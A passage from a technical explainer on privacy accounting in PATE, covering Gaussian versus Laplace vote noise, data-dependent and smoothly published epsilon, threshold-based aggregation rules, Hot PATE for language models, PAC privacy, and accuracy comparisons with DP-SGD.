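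Higher orders would have lowered some of these figures. For 100 labels with votes of 200, 30 and 20, order 8 gives ε of about 1.49, while order 33 gives about 0.51. So the data-dependent ε in the 2016 paper can be higher than necessary for a student whose teachers nearly always agree. Higher orders help less when several labels are contested, because the data-independent bound grows with the square of the order.

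### Gaussian noise

The 2018 version of the vote, which Papernot and colleagues call GNMax, uses Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Its Rényi cost at order α is double the α/(2σ²) of a Gaussian release with sensitivity 1, because a changed vote alters two counts. Each label therefore costs at most

α/σ²

This bound treats the label as if the developer had published all the noisy counts and the student had picked the largest. Since the counts stay secret, the true privacy cost may be lower. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (2024) analyses the choice of a winner directly. It proves a guarantee with δ = 0 when the counts have a fixed range, as votes from a fixed number of teachers do. Publishing the Gaussian counts cannot satisfy such a guarantee. However, the new bound has no simple formula, and the guarantee disappears as the range grows without limit.

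The data-dependent calculation again starts from the probability of a wrong winner, which for Gaussian noise satisfies

q ≤ ½ Σ erfc((n* − n_j) / (2σ))

where n* is the leader's vote count, n_j is the count of class j, and the sum runs over every class except the leader. The function erfc is the complementary error function, which falls very quickly as its argument grows. Half of erfc(g/(2σ)) is the probability that a class g votes behind the leader overtakes it.

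Papernot and colleagues illustrate the advantage of Gaussian over Laplace noise with a lead of four times the noise scale. They estimate the chance of a wrong winner at about 0.018 with Laplace noise and 10⁻⁷ with Gaussian noise. Both estimates come from rough formulas, and the Gaussian one is much too low, since their own bound gives ½ erfc(2), or about 0.0023. The advantage is still very large when both kinds of noise have the same worst-case privacy cost, as Gaussian noise with σ = 14.1 and Laplace noise of scale 20 do at orders up to 20. With votes of 200, 30 and 20, switching from this Laplace noise to the Gaussian noise lowers q from 0.0018 to about 10⁻¹⁷.

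The theorem that uses q to lower the privacy bound is harder to prove for Gaussian noise. With Laplace noise, no label can have a privacy loss above 2γ, and the 2016 proof relies on this limit. The Rényi guarantee for Gaussian noise limits only an average of the loss at each order. The 2018 theorem therefore uses the guarantees at two higher orders. One limits how much the unlikely labels can contribute, and the other limits how far their total probability can rise on a neighbouring dataset. Together with q, these give a bound at the lower order that the developer wants, which approaches zero as q does. Papernot and colleagues also give formulas for the best pair of higher orders. If the bound exceeds α/σ², or the theorem's conditions fail, the developer counts α/σ² for the label instead.

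For example, they used σ = 40 with 250 teachers on MNIST. With this σ, the vote of 200, 30 and 20 has q of about 0.0035. At order 14, the label's privacy cost is about 0.0014, compared with 0.00875 when the votes are not taken into account. The privacy cost for the vote of 90, 85 and 75 is not reduced here either, because the bound on q exceeds 1.

They tested the method on Glyph, a set of images of 150 different typed symbols, with 5,000 teachers and δ = 10⁻⁸. The standard advanced composition theorem gave ε = 8.42 for one student and ε = 10.14 for another. They write that the data-dependent analysis brought both below 1, but their results table lists 2.03 for the first and 0.837 for the second, reductions of about fourfold and twelvefold. Part of the reduction comes from aggregation rules that withhold labels when the teachers disagree, because those labels would add the most to ε.

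*PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), a method for generating synthetic data tables, still uses this accounting. It applies the 2018 theorem to each label and falls back to α/σ² where necessary. This replaces PATE-GAN's earlier Laplace-based accountant, which the paper describes as numerically unstable when the teachers' vote is close.

### Why the resulting ε is a secret

An ε calculated from the votes reveals information about them. Suppose the teachers' votes split 200, 30 and 20 on each of the 100 images labelled for a student. At order 8, ε is 1.486. If changing one record made one teacher switch from the leading class to the second on all 100 images, ε would be 1.489. An attacker who knew every other record could calculate ε for each possible value of the missing one and see which matches the published figure. Publishing the exact ε would therefore undo the protection from the noise added to the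 votes.

Adding noise to ε solves this, but the right amount of noise is hard to choose. One record can alter a teacher's vote on every public example, so the total privacy cost over many labels can be highly sensitive to that record. Papernot and colleagues point out that the total can change by more than the cost of one label.

The change in ε is usually much smaller for the actual dataset. The largest change that one record can cause starting from a particular dataset is that dataset's local sensitivity. When the teachers agree strongly, no single vote changes ε by much, so noise scaled to the local sensitivity would be small. But the local sensitivity depends on the private data, so an attacker could learn from the amount of noise how close the votes were.

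Nissim and colleagues, who developed the sample-and-aggregate method, had a solution, which they call smooth sensitivity. It takes the local sensitivity of the dataset and of all datasets near it, and gives less weight to those further away:

S(D) = max over k of e^(−βk) · L_k(D)

Here L_k(D) is the largest local sensitivity among all datasets that differ from D in at most k records, and β is a small positive number. If the dataset is far from any close vote, the large sensitivities get a small weight and S(D) stays small. Changing one record can alter S(D) by at most a factor of e^β, so the size of noise proportional to S(D) reveals little about that record. In PATE, Papernot and colleagues measure distance by how many teachers' votes would have to change. Much of the 2018 paper's appendix explains how to compute S(D) without checking every possible set of votes.

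In their MNIST example, the student submitted 640 images and the teachers labelled about 283. The labels had a Rényi ε of 1.18 at order 14, which converts to ε = 2.00. The smooth sensitivity was 0.0618, and Papernot and colleagues multiplied it by 6.23 to get noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. Publishing the noisy figure adds 0.52 at order 14, which raises the total ε to 2.52. In both conversions to ε, they divide ln(1/δ) by 14, although their own rule is to divide by 13. Using 13 would raise the 2.52 to about 2.59.

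| Student | δ | ε before publication | ε including the cost of publication | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN | 10⁻⁶ | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Adult (census data) | 10⁻⁵ | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph, one round of labels | 10⁻⁸ | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, two rounds of labels | 10⁻⁸ | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

Publishing the privacy estimate raises ε by 10% to 26% in these examples. Papernot and colleagues report that the increase stays under 50% of the raw estimate, even with one standard deviation of noise added. They call the results somewhat optimistic because they used the full data to choose some of the settings. The standard deviations also depend on the data, so a developer could not publish them without further analysis.

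The 2016 paper describes this procedure but does not apply it. It reports the values 2.04 and 8.19 without noise, and Papernot and colleagues say only that the noise needed would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN. Strictly, publishing those two values leaked a small amount of information about the training data, which is harmless for public digit images but would matter for hospital data.

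### Whether a data-dependent ε is a guarantee

Publishing ε safely does not make it a differential privacy guarantee for the student. *Generalized PTR* (Redberg, Zhu and Wang, 2023) points out that the noisy ε can be lower than the true one. In the MNIST example, the noise has an average of zero, so the published ε is below the true value of 2.52 half the time.

Differential privacy requires the same limit for every possible dataset, but a data-dependent ε covers only the dataset at hand and its neighbours. Redberg and colleagues note that an algorithm's formal guarantee is no better than its worst case. By that standard, the guarantee for the 2016 MNIST student is ε = 5.3, not 2.04. Ignoring δ, an attacker's 1% suspicion could rise to at most 7% at ε = 2.04, but to 67% at ε = 5.3. The lower figure is still informative about how much the labels reveal of the teachers' actual data, but the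 developer could not have promised it before seeing the votes.

Redberg and colleagues propose a way to get a formal guarantee from the data-dependent ε. The developer sets a privacy budget in advance, collects the noisy labels, and calculates an upper limit on the data-dependent ε, adding noise and a margin large enough that the limit is almost certainly above the true value. If the limit is within the budget, the developer trains and releases the student, and otherwise releases nothing. The formal guarantee is the budget plus the privacy loss from the test. This works because the test is private and a student whose true ε exceeds the budget almost never passes.

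The MNIST experiments used 400 teachers and 200 labels. With images chosen because the teachers agreed on them, the test kept much of the benefit of the data-dependent analysis. With images chosen for disagreement, the method still did well when there was little noise on the votes, but with more noise the worst-case calculation gave a lower ε. If the developer sets the budget too low, the process yields no student, even though the test has used up some privacy.

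### How much the figure varies

How far the data-dependent ε falls below the worst-case ε depends on the private data, the teachers and the public examples the student submits. Yovine, Mayr and colleagues measured this on recordings of heartbeats in five classes in *An Assessment of the Application of Private Aggregation of Ensemble Models* (2021). They used 200 teachers, Laplace noise of scale 20 and 900 labels per student, and trained ten students on different random samples. The worst-case ε was 20.27 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The median data-dependent ε was 5.96, but the middle half of the results spanned 13.15, so a single run could have given an ε far below the worst case or close to it.

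Yovine and colleagues also studied a student whose own examples are private, so someone must add noise to them before the teachers see them. In this setting, the reduction in privacy loss for teacher agreement disappeared. For almost every noise level, the median privacy loss was 20.41, slightly above the worst-case figure. The worst-case bound gives this value for 900 labels at order 2, but the best order is about 1.75, which a program that tries only whole numbers misses. The teachers' votes on the noisy heartbeats were evidently too divided for any reduction, even though the accuracy of the resulting students fell by only 7 to 8 percentage points. Public examples unlike the teachers' training data could have a similar effect, which is a concern for any PATE user without well-matched public data.

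The calculation is also easy to get wrong in software. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public implementations of PATE-GAN, in which teachers vote on whether artificial records look real. Three had errors in the moments accountant, and two others, including the first version released with the original paper, did not track the privacy cost at all. The researchers ran membership inference attacks against all six and found that each leaked more than its stated ε allowed, partly because of other mistakes, such as how the programs divided the data among the teachers. They also argue that the ε PATE-GAN computes from its teachers' votes should itself be released privately.

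## Aggregation rules that answer only when teachers agree

Tighter accounting lowers the ε a developer can prove for a given set of labels. Changing the voting rule can lower it further, because it changes which labels the student gets. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues changed the rule by replacing Laplace noise with Gaussian noise and withholding the label when the teachers disagreed.

### Why many classes favour Gaussian noise

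Each class gets its own noise draw, so every extra class adds another chance that the wrong class wins. Let x be the number of votes by which a class trails the leader, divided by the noise scale. The chance that this class overtakes the leader falls roughly like exp(−x) with Laplace noise and roughly like exp(−x²/4) with Gaussian noise. The divisor is 4 rather than 2 because both classes receive noise.

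Papernot and colleagues use the example of a leading class whose vote margin over each rival is four times the noise scale (x = 4). The exact chance that noise puts one rival ahead is then about 2.7% with Laplace noise and 0.23% with Gaussian noise. With nine such rivals, the chance that any of them comes out ahead is at most about 25% with Laplace noise and 2% with Gaussian noise. With the 149 rivals in the Glyph dataset, the Gaussian bound is 35%, while the Laplace bound exceeds 100% and so gives no information.

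A fairer comparison uses Laplace and Gaussian noise with the same privacy loss, such as the earlier pair with Laplace scale 20 and Gaussian σ = 14.1. For that pair, the table shows roughly how many votes ahead the leading class must be to keep the total chance of a wrong winner below 1%, if all the other classes are equally far behind.

| Classes | Lead needed with Laplace noise | Lead needed with Gaussian noise |
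|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | 61 |
| 150 | 215 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 85 |

An ensemble of 250 teachers could never meet the Laplace requirement for 1,000 classes, even with a unanimous vote.

Papernot and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on Glyph with 1,000 teachers, measuring the accuracy of the noisy labels and calculating ε for 4,000 labels. At the same accuracy, Gaussian noise had a lower ε. They also varied the number of teachers from 100 to 5,000, which cut each teacher's share of the data from 650,000 examples to 13,000. Larger ensembles did better because they could tolerate more noise and each teacher still had enough data.

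*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether noise with fewer very large draws than Gaussian noise gives more accurate labels at the same ε. It used a family of distributions controlled by a number β, where β = 1 is Laplace noise and β = 2 is Gaussian noise. Above 2, very large draws become rarer, but the typical draw must be larger to give the same guarantee. On the votes of PATE's 250 teachers for 10,000 MNIST and 10,000 SVHN images, values of β from 1 to 2.5 performed about equally, and larger values slightly worse. In simulated votes where the teachers' most popular class was the correct one, values near 2 were close to optimal.

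The near-tie between Laplace and Gaussian noise is consistent with the Glyph result. MNIST and SVHN have only ten classes, and the Laplace noise in these tests had a scale of at most 7 votes, compared with 20 in the original PATE experiments. Rinberg and colleagues also calculated ε without the discount for agreement among teachers, which favors Gaussian noise because it makes a wrong winner so unlikely. Their study is good evidence against looking for a better β, but it provides little evidence about tasks with many classes.

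### Confident-GNMax

The few contested images that use up most of the privacy budget also get the least reliable labels, because a label's privacy loss rises with q, the probability that noise changes the label from the class with the most votes. Even that class may be wrong, since images on which teachers trained on different data disagree are often ambiguous or unusual.

The Confident-GNMax rule therefore checks for agreement before it gives a label:

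1. The developer counts the votes and takes the largest count.
2. The developer adds a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ₁ to that count.
3. If the result reaches a threshold T, the developer adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every class's count and releases the class with the highest total.
4. Otherwise the developer releases no label, and the student discards the image.

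The check needs noise because a refusal can also reveal how a teacher voted. Suppose the threshold T is 200, and an attacker knows that 199 of 249 teachers chose the leading class but doesn't know the 250th teacher's vote. Without noise, the attacker could infer from a refusal that this teacher chose another class. The rule also assumes that a trusted party sees the exact votes, so a federated server that must not see them cannot run the check in this form.

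One record can change the largest count by at most 1, so the check costs α/(2σ₁²) at Rényi order α. Choosing the winner costs up to α/σ₂², as for any GNMax label. The ratio of the two is

(α/σ₂²) / (α/(2σ₁²)) = 2(σ₁/σ₂)²

For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers with T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. With these settings, the worst-case privacy loss from releasing a label is about 28 times the loss from a check (2 × (150/40)²).

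The check must add little privacy loss because it runs on every image, including those that get no label. For the MNIST student, the 640 checks added about 0.20 at order 14, and the 283 labels would add 2.48 in the worst case. The reported total was 1.18, so if the checks are counted in full, agreement among the teachers reduced the privacy loss from the labels to about 0.98. With σ₁ = 40, the checks alone would have added 2.8.

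This much noise makes the check very imprecise. With the MNIST settings, an image on which all 250 teachers agree passes only 63% of the time, and one with 200 votes for the leading class passes half the time. A contested image, with votes of 90, 85 and 75, still passes 23% of the time. This is tolerable because a refusal adds only 0.0003 to the privacy loss at order 14, and the student can submit another public image. With the check, the average privacy loss from the contested image falls from 0.0088 to about 0.0023.

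A higher threshold T makes the check more selective but also rejects more images on which most teachers agree. Papernot and colleagues show this with 25,000 Glyph images, 5,000 teachers and σ₁ = 1,500. At T = 3,500, an image with 4,500 votes for the leading class passes about 75% of the time, and one with 1,500 votes passes about 9% of the time. At T = 5,000, these rates fall to about 37% and 1%. They recommend setting T between 60% and 80% of the number of teachers, but several of their best settings are outside this range, including T = 300 with 250 teachers for SVHN and the census data, and T = 1,000 with 5,000 teachers for the most accurate Glyph student.

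When the check selects well, the labels' privacy loss is far below the worst case. In one Glyph run, with T = 3,500, σ₁ = 1,500 and σ₂ = 100, the student submitted 6,000 images and received about 3,400 labels. Papernot and colleagues report that the checks used between a third and a half of the privacy budget, although a label's worst-case privacy loss was 450 times that of a check. The labels must therefore have used less than 1% of their worst-case total.

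An older tool, the sparse vector technique, also uses a noisy threshold to decide which questions to answer, and its privacy loss grows only with the number it answers. According to Papernot and colleagues, it doesn't seem to help PATE, because PATE answers a constant fraction of its questions instead of a rare few.

They also found evidence that the images that pass the check have better labels. For a fixed number of labels, students trained on the private labels almost always did better than students trained on labels without noise. Noise cannot improve a label, so the check had probably removed the images with bad labels.

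However, the student may miss some of those images. In Glyph, some classes are at least five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the images have the wrong label. Teachers can disagree on both rare symbols and mislabelled images, and the check cannot distinguish between the two. A student could therefore get few labels for the rare classes, which already need more questions than the common ones.

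### Interactive-GNMax

Confident-GNMax can spend privacy on labels that the student would have guessed anyway. Interactive-GNMax avoids this by comparing the teachers' votes with the student's own predictions:

1. The student gives a probability for each class.
2. The developer multiplies each probability by the number of teachers and subtracts the result from that class's vote count.
3. The developer adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the largest difference. If the result reaches T, the student gets a noisy label, as in Confident-GNMax.
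4. If the result is below T and the student is confident enough, the student's own prediction becomes the label.
5. Otherwise the student gets no label.

Suppose 250 teachers cast 200, 30 and 20 votes for three classes. If the student's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, subtracting 250 times each probability from the vote counts gives −25, 17.5 and 7.5. The largest difference is far below any reasonable threshold, so the teachers usually don't answer. If the student instead gives the second class 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the largest difference is 175, and the teachers will probably correct the mistake.

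This check uses no more of the privacy budget than the earlier one. The student's predictions are post-processing of earlier noisy labels, so subtracting them from the votes doesn't increase the effect one record can have on the result.

The rule first compares the student's prediction with the teachers' votes so that the student does not reinforce its own confident mistakes. This protection is incomplete because the check is noisy. The Glyph experiment used 5,000 teachers, with T = 3,500 and σ₁ = 2,000. If all the teachers chose one class and the student was certain of another, the noisy difference would fall below the threshold about 23% of the time, and the student would then train on its own error.

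The interactive rule is of little use to an untrained student, so Papernot and colleagues used it in a second round. They first trained a Glyph student on the 3,400 labels from Confident-GNMax, at ε of about 0.59. The student then submitted 10,000 more images under the interactive rule, which brought the total ε to 0.84. Results were best when the two rounds used about the same amount of the privacy budget. The final student was about two percentage points less accurate than the best Confident-GNMax student, which had a much higher ε.

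They write that the teachers answered 10,422 questions over the two rounds, but their results table lists 4,341. The larger figure may include images for which the student trained on its own prediction, but they don't explain the difference.

### Adding votes to the winner

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Deep Learning with Smooth Sensitivity*, proposed a rule that seems to avoid the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Their Immutable Noisy ArgMax adds a very large constant c to the leading class's count before adding noise. Their experiments used c = 10¹⁰⁰ and a noise scale of about 10¹⁰, so the noise could practically never change the winning class. They report ε ≈ 0 for 9,000 MNIST labels and 10,000 SVHN labels.

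Sun and colleagues argue that if the leading class is several votes ahead, changing one record cannot replace it. The constant therefore stays with that class and the counts change by only 1, which is negligible compared with noise of scale 10¹⁰. If the vote is nearly tied, however, one record can move the whole constant to another class. They acknowledge that the worst-case sensitivity is c + 1, and use smooth sensitivity to avoid it.

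Their version of smooth sensitivity considers only datasets that differ from the real one in a single record, while the original definition covers datasets at every distance. The difference matters when c is 10¹⁰⁰. If the votes are 200, 30 and 20, about 85 teachers would have to switch to create a tie. With a weight of e^(−0.1) per record, the tie still contributes about 0.0002 × c, or 2 × 10⁹⁶. Noise of scale 10¹⁰ is far too small to hide that, and the noise required grows in proportion to c.

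The claim of ε ≈ 0 can also be refuted without calculation. Because the noise almost never changes the winner, the rule in effect releases the most popular class without noise. A single teacher can then change the result of a close vote by switching classes, which a small ε would rule out. The label accuracies that Sun and colleagues report on MNIST are consistent with this, at 94.33% for their rule and 94.37% for votes without noise.

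The developer could release labels only when the lead is large, but that decision would depend on the private votes and so would also need noise. Confident-GNMax adds this noise and counts the privacy loss from the check. Sun and colleagues instead report answering every one of the student's images, including any with close votes. Their best MNIST student reaches 97.8% accuracy with only five teachers, so each vote matters a great deal.

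*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists the rule among teacher-student methods but does not test it. The paper replicates 11 other methods, all of which add noise during training, and only seven fully achieved their claimed improvements outside their original settings.

### When several answers are right

Teachers are less likely to agree when they are language models, because a sentence can continue in many ways, while an image of a 3 has one correct label. If 512 teachers each pick the next token (a word or part of a word) from 100 equally good ones, each token gets about five votes. Enough noise to protect privacy would hide the differences between such small counts, and the query would fail a threshold check and go unanswered. Making the teachers choose more predictable words would restore agreement,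 but the student would then learn a less varied version of the language in the private data.

*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) solves this by coordinating the teachers' random choices. Normally each teacher samples a token independently. In Hot PATE, the ensemble draws one random number u_j for each token j from an exponential distribution, and all the teachers use the same numbers. Each teacher then votes for the token with the largest p_j/u_j, where p_j is the probability that this teacher gives to token j.

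For example, suppose the shared numbers for three tokens are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A teacher with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets ratios of 0.42, 0.75 and 0.22, so it votes for the second token. A teacher with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 also votes for the second token. A teacher with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 votes for the first. New random numbers would often make all three choose a different token.

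With shared randomness, each teacher still picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token, but the teachers' votes become correlated. If every teacher gives a token a 2% probability, independent sampling gives it about 2% of the votes every time. Shared randomness gives it nearly all the votes about 2% of the time, provided the teachers' probabilities are similar. A rare token that many teachers support can therefore win occasionally, as it should.

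The privacy analysis stays the same. The shared numbers do not depend on the private data, and each teacher's vote depends only on those numbers and its own probabilities. Changing one record therefore still changes at most one vote, so a developer can apply GNMax or Confident-GNMax to the counts. The larger leads also reduce the privacy loss when the accounting uses the actual votes.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with in-context learning, in which each teacher is a shared language model with part of the private data in its prompt. Adding a teacher requires no training, so the amount of private data is the main limit on the number of teachers. They used the number of votes a token needs before the ensemble may release it as a proxy for privacy loss, since a higher threshold allows more noise.

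In the first test, each of 512 teachers had ten instructions from Dolly, a public dataset of requests for chatbots, and the ensemble wrote new ones. When half the teachers had to agree, shared randomness allowed a wide range of first words, while independent voting allowed only one. For an instruction that began "What does the word 'ch", independent voting produced nothing when more than 17% of the teachers had to agree.

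The second test used invented facts, so the model couldn't know the answers from its training. Each of 10,000 prompts listed numbers that a resident of "planet Z" eats for breakfast. One number was private to that prompt, and the other 20 or 100 were common to all prompts. The ensemble had to name an edible number, ideally not a private one. With 100 common numbers, no token averaged more than 3% of the votes under independent voting, while with shared randomness some token received over 25% in most votes. To let through tokens that together held 20% of all votes, independent voting needed a threshold of 250 or lower, compared with 2,000 for shared randomness. Cohen and colleagues count this as an eightfold saving in privacy budget.

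These experiments measured thresholds, not the ε of a complete generated text, which requires another vote for every token. Hot PATE also needs access to the teachers' probabilities or to their random number generator, which commercial services may not offer. Without either, the developer can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, which takes more computation but causes no further loss of privacy.

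### Noise set by the ensemble's disagreement

PATE adds a fixed amount of noise, and agreement among teachers only lowers the privacy loss that the developer calculates afterwards. Another approach bases the amount of noise on how much the teachers disagree. It relies on PAC privacy, which limits how much an output reveals about a secret drawn at random from a known set of possibilities. PAC privacy requires protection only on average over that draw, while differential privacy requires it for every possible dataset.

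*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applies this to classifiers that answer many questions. After each answer, the curator (whoever holds the private models) updates the probability that an observer would assign to each possible secret, then uses those probabilities to set the noise for the next answer. The paper measures leakage as mutual information, the average amount that the answers reveal about the secret. Total leakage is at most the sum of the limits for each answer, even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

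Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, extended the method to text. They drew 128 overlapping selections, called worlds, from the private text, with every record in exactly 64 of them, and trained a small add-on to a public language model for each world. The secret is which world is the real one. For each new token, the public model proposes candidates, and the model with each world's add-on votes for one. The curator adds noise to the real world's vote in proportion to the disagreement among the worlds, and releases the winner. If the worlds are unanimous, the vote cannot reveal which one is real, so the curator adds no noise.

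An attacker who knows this design starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a given record is in the real world. In the strictest setting, each token may reveal at most 2⁻³² units of information, or about 0.00023 after a million tokens, which limits the attacker's chance to 51.08%. The system still kept 74% of the improvement that the public model gained from training on the private text. At the same limit on membership inference, it also kept far more of its accuracy than PMixED, a differentially private method for predicting tokens. PMixED adds more protection per token as the planned number of tokens grows.

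The 51.08% limit is an average over the random choice of world, so it can't be converted into an ε and compared with PATE's. In these worlds, a record can affect half of the 128 votes, whereas PATE is designed so that a record can affect only one teacher's vote.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested what this means for private text by forcing their models to memorise a planted string. At a privacy budget where membership inference did no better than chance, the system still produced the string, at essentially the same rate whether or not the real world's models had memorised it. Someone who saw the output would learn the string, but not whether it came from the real world's data.

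## What accuracy PATE gives up for privacy

A PATE student is usually less accurate than a model trained directly on the private data. Each teacher sees only a small part of the data, the noise makes some labels wrong, and the student gets few labels because each one adds to ε. Reducing one of these problems usually makes another worse.

### How many teachers to train

The leading class's margin grows with the number of teachers. A lead of 60% of the votes is 60 votes with 100 teachers and 600 votes with 1,000, so the larger ensemble can use ten times as much noise without giving more wrong labels. The worst-case privacy loss from a GNMax label is α/σ², so ten times the noise reduces it to a hundredth.

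The table shows the effect for 1,000 labels at δ = 10⁻⁵, with σ set to 16% of the number of teachers, as in the 2018 MNIST experiment. It leaves out the threshold checks and any reduction in privacy loss from agreement among teachers.

| Teachers | σ | Worst-case ε for 1,000 labels | MNIST images per teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 17.3 | 600 |
| 250 | 40 | 6.0 | 240 |
| 500 | 80 | 2.8 | 120 |
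| 1,000 | 160 | 1.4 | 60 |

These figures depend on the teachers in a large ensemble agreeing as strongly as those in a small one. That eventually stops being true, because a teacher with 60 images has seen only about six examples of each digit. It makes more mistakes, so the votes spread out and the margin no longer keeps up with the noise.

In Papernot and colleagues' 2016 experiments, the 250 teachers had an average accuracy of 83.86% on MNIST and 83.18% on SVHN, while a single model trained on all the data reached 99.18% and 92.8%. SVHN's house numbers are harder to read than MNIST's digits, but each SVHN teacher had roughly ten times as much data because the extended SVHN set has about 600,000 training images.

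Voting recovers much of the accuracy that individual teachers lose, because teachers trained on different images tend to make different mistakes. Even with Laplace noise of scale 20, the ensemble correctly labelled 93.18% of MNIST test images and 87.79% of SVHN test images.

Tasks with more classes need larger ensembles and leave each teacher with fewer examples of each class. Glyph, which covers 150 typed symbols, could support 5,000 teachers only because it has about 65 million training images, enough to give each teacher about 87 images per symbol. Few owners of sensitive data have close to 65 million labelled records.

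### What the student gets from public data

The 2016 MNIST student reached 98.00% accuracy after learning from 100 labels, about seven of which would have been wrong at the ensemble's accuracy. It was more accurate than its labels because it also learned from unlabelled images. The SVHN student was also more accurate than its ensemble.

Papernot and colleagues warn that PATE may not work as well on medical data as on images of digits. People designed digits to look different from one another, but a healthy scan and a diseased one may look nearly the same.

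The student's accuracy also depends on how it learns from unlabelled images. For Glyph, Papernot and colleagues found that generative adversarial networks worked less well than they had on digits, and switched to virtual adversarial training. This method finds the small change to each image that would most alter the student's prediction, and trains the student not to change its prediction in response. It needs no labels, so it adds nothing to ε.

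Extra labels are worth the added privacy loss only while the student still has much to learn from them. Going from 100 to 1,000 labels on MNIST raised ε from 2.04 to 8.03 and accuracy from 98.00% to 98.10%, a difference of one image in the 1,000-image test set. On SVHN, however, going from 500 to 1,000 labels raised ε from 5.04 to 8.19 and accuracy from 82.72% to 90.66%.

### The 2016 and 2018 results

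| Dataset | Rule | Labels | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LNMax (2016) | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | LNMax (2016) | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | LNMax (2016) | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident-GNMax | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
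| Glyph | LNMax | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The value of δ is 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and Adult, 10⁻⁶ for SVHN and 10⁻⁸ for Glyph. All the ε values depend on the teachers' actual votes.

Papernot and colleagues reused the 2016 teachers' votes for the three older datasets, so the improvement did not come from better teachers. On SVHN, the new rule gave the student three times as many labels as the old one while using about 60% of the ε.

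The Adult task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The teachers and the student were random forests (collections of decision trees), and each teacher had about 130 records. The loss of two points of accuracy shows that PATE can work with models other than neural networks.

The 2018 paper reports two results for the Confident-GNMax student on Glyph, 73.5% accuracy at ε = 1.02 in the text and 75.5% at ε = 2.03 in the results table. The figures used above come from the table because they fit the rest of the paper better. The text also says that about 1,300 of 12,000 questions went unanswered and that the student finished seven points below the non-private model. This matches the table's 10,762 labels and 75.5% accuracy, whereas 73.5% would be nearly nine points below.

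Noise on the votes probably explains only part of the Glyph loss. Papernot and colleagues mention that a model trained on 200,000 labels, almost twenty times as many, reached only 77%. That was a gain of less than two points, and most of the gap to 82.2% remained. They suspect that the rare symbols and mislabelled images are responsible.

The accuracy losses on MNIST and SVHN look small partly because of how the papers measure them. An accuracy of 98.5% instead of 99.2% means nearly twice as many errors. Papernot and colleagues also acknowledge that their non-private SVHN model was below the best of its time, so choosing PATE over a strong non-private model would have meant giving up more accuracy than the table shows.

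### Compared with adding noise during training

The main alternative to PATE is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which trains a single model on all the private data. It comes from the same 2016 work as the moments accountant. At each step, it does the following:

1. Draw a random batch of private examples.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
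4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divide by the batch size L.
5. Move the weights a small distance against the result.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

g = (1/L) · [ Σ g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²) ]

where ‖g_i‖ is the length of example i's gradient. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The limit ensures that one example can change the sum by at most C, so noise of a fixed size can hide it.

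DP-SGD needs no public data and does not split the private data, but at every training step it adds noise to the update for every weight, or a million values for a model with a million weights. PATE adds noise only to the vote counts. A ten-class task has ten counts per label, regardless of the student's size.

In 2016, PATE compared favourably with earlier private methods. On MNIST, it reached 98% accuracy at ε = 2.04, while DP-SGD had reached 97% at ε = 8. On SVHN, the best earlier private result was about 92%, but its privacy guarantee applied separately to each of 300,000 parameters, and Papernot and colleagues put the total ε above 600,000.

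DP-SGD has since improved a great deal. In their 2025 replication study, Bao and Bindschaedler measured its performance over 500 training runs for each setting. They trained one network from scratch on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and fine-tuned a larger network pretrained on a public image collection.

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
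|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from scratch | 96.80% | 98.27% | 98.51% | 99.17% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 42.45% | 60.20% | 66.56% | 77.56% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 97.83% | 98.00% | 98.01% | 98.32% |

These ε values hold for any dataset, while PATE's published values depend on how strongly its teachers agreed. By worst-case accounting, the 2016 MNIST student has ε = 5.3, and the 2018 student has about 3.2. The 2016 student's 98.0% accuracy is therefore slightly worse than DP-SGD now achieves at ε = 4. The 2018 student's 98.5% is slightly better, but the margin is smaller than the typical variation between DP-SGD runs. PATE also had thousands of unlabelled images from the same source as the private data.

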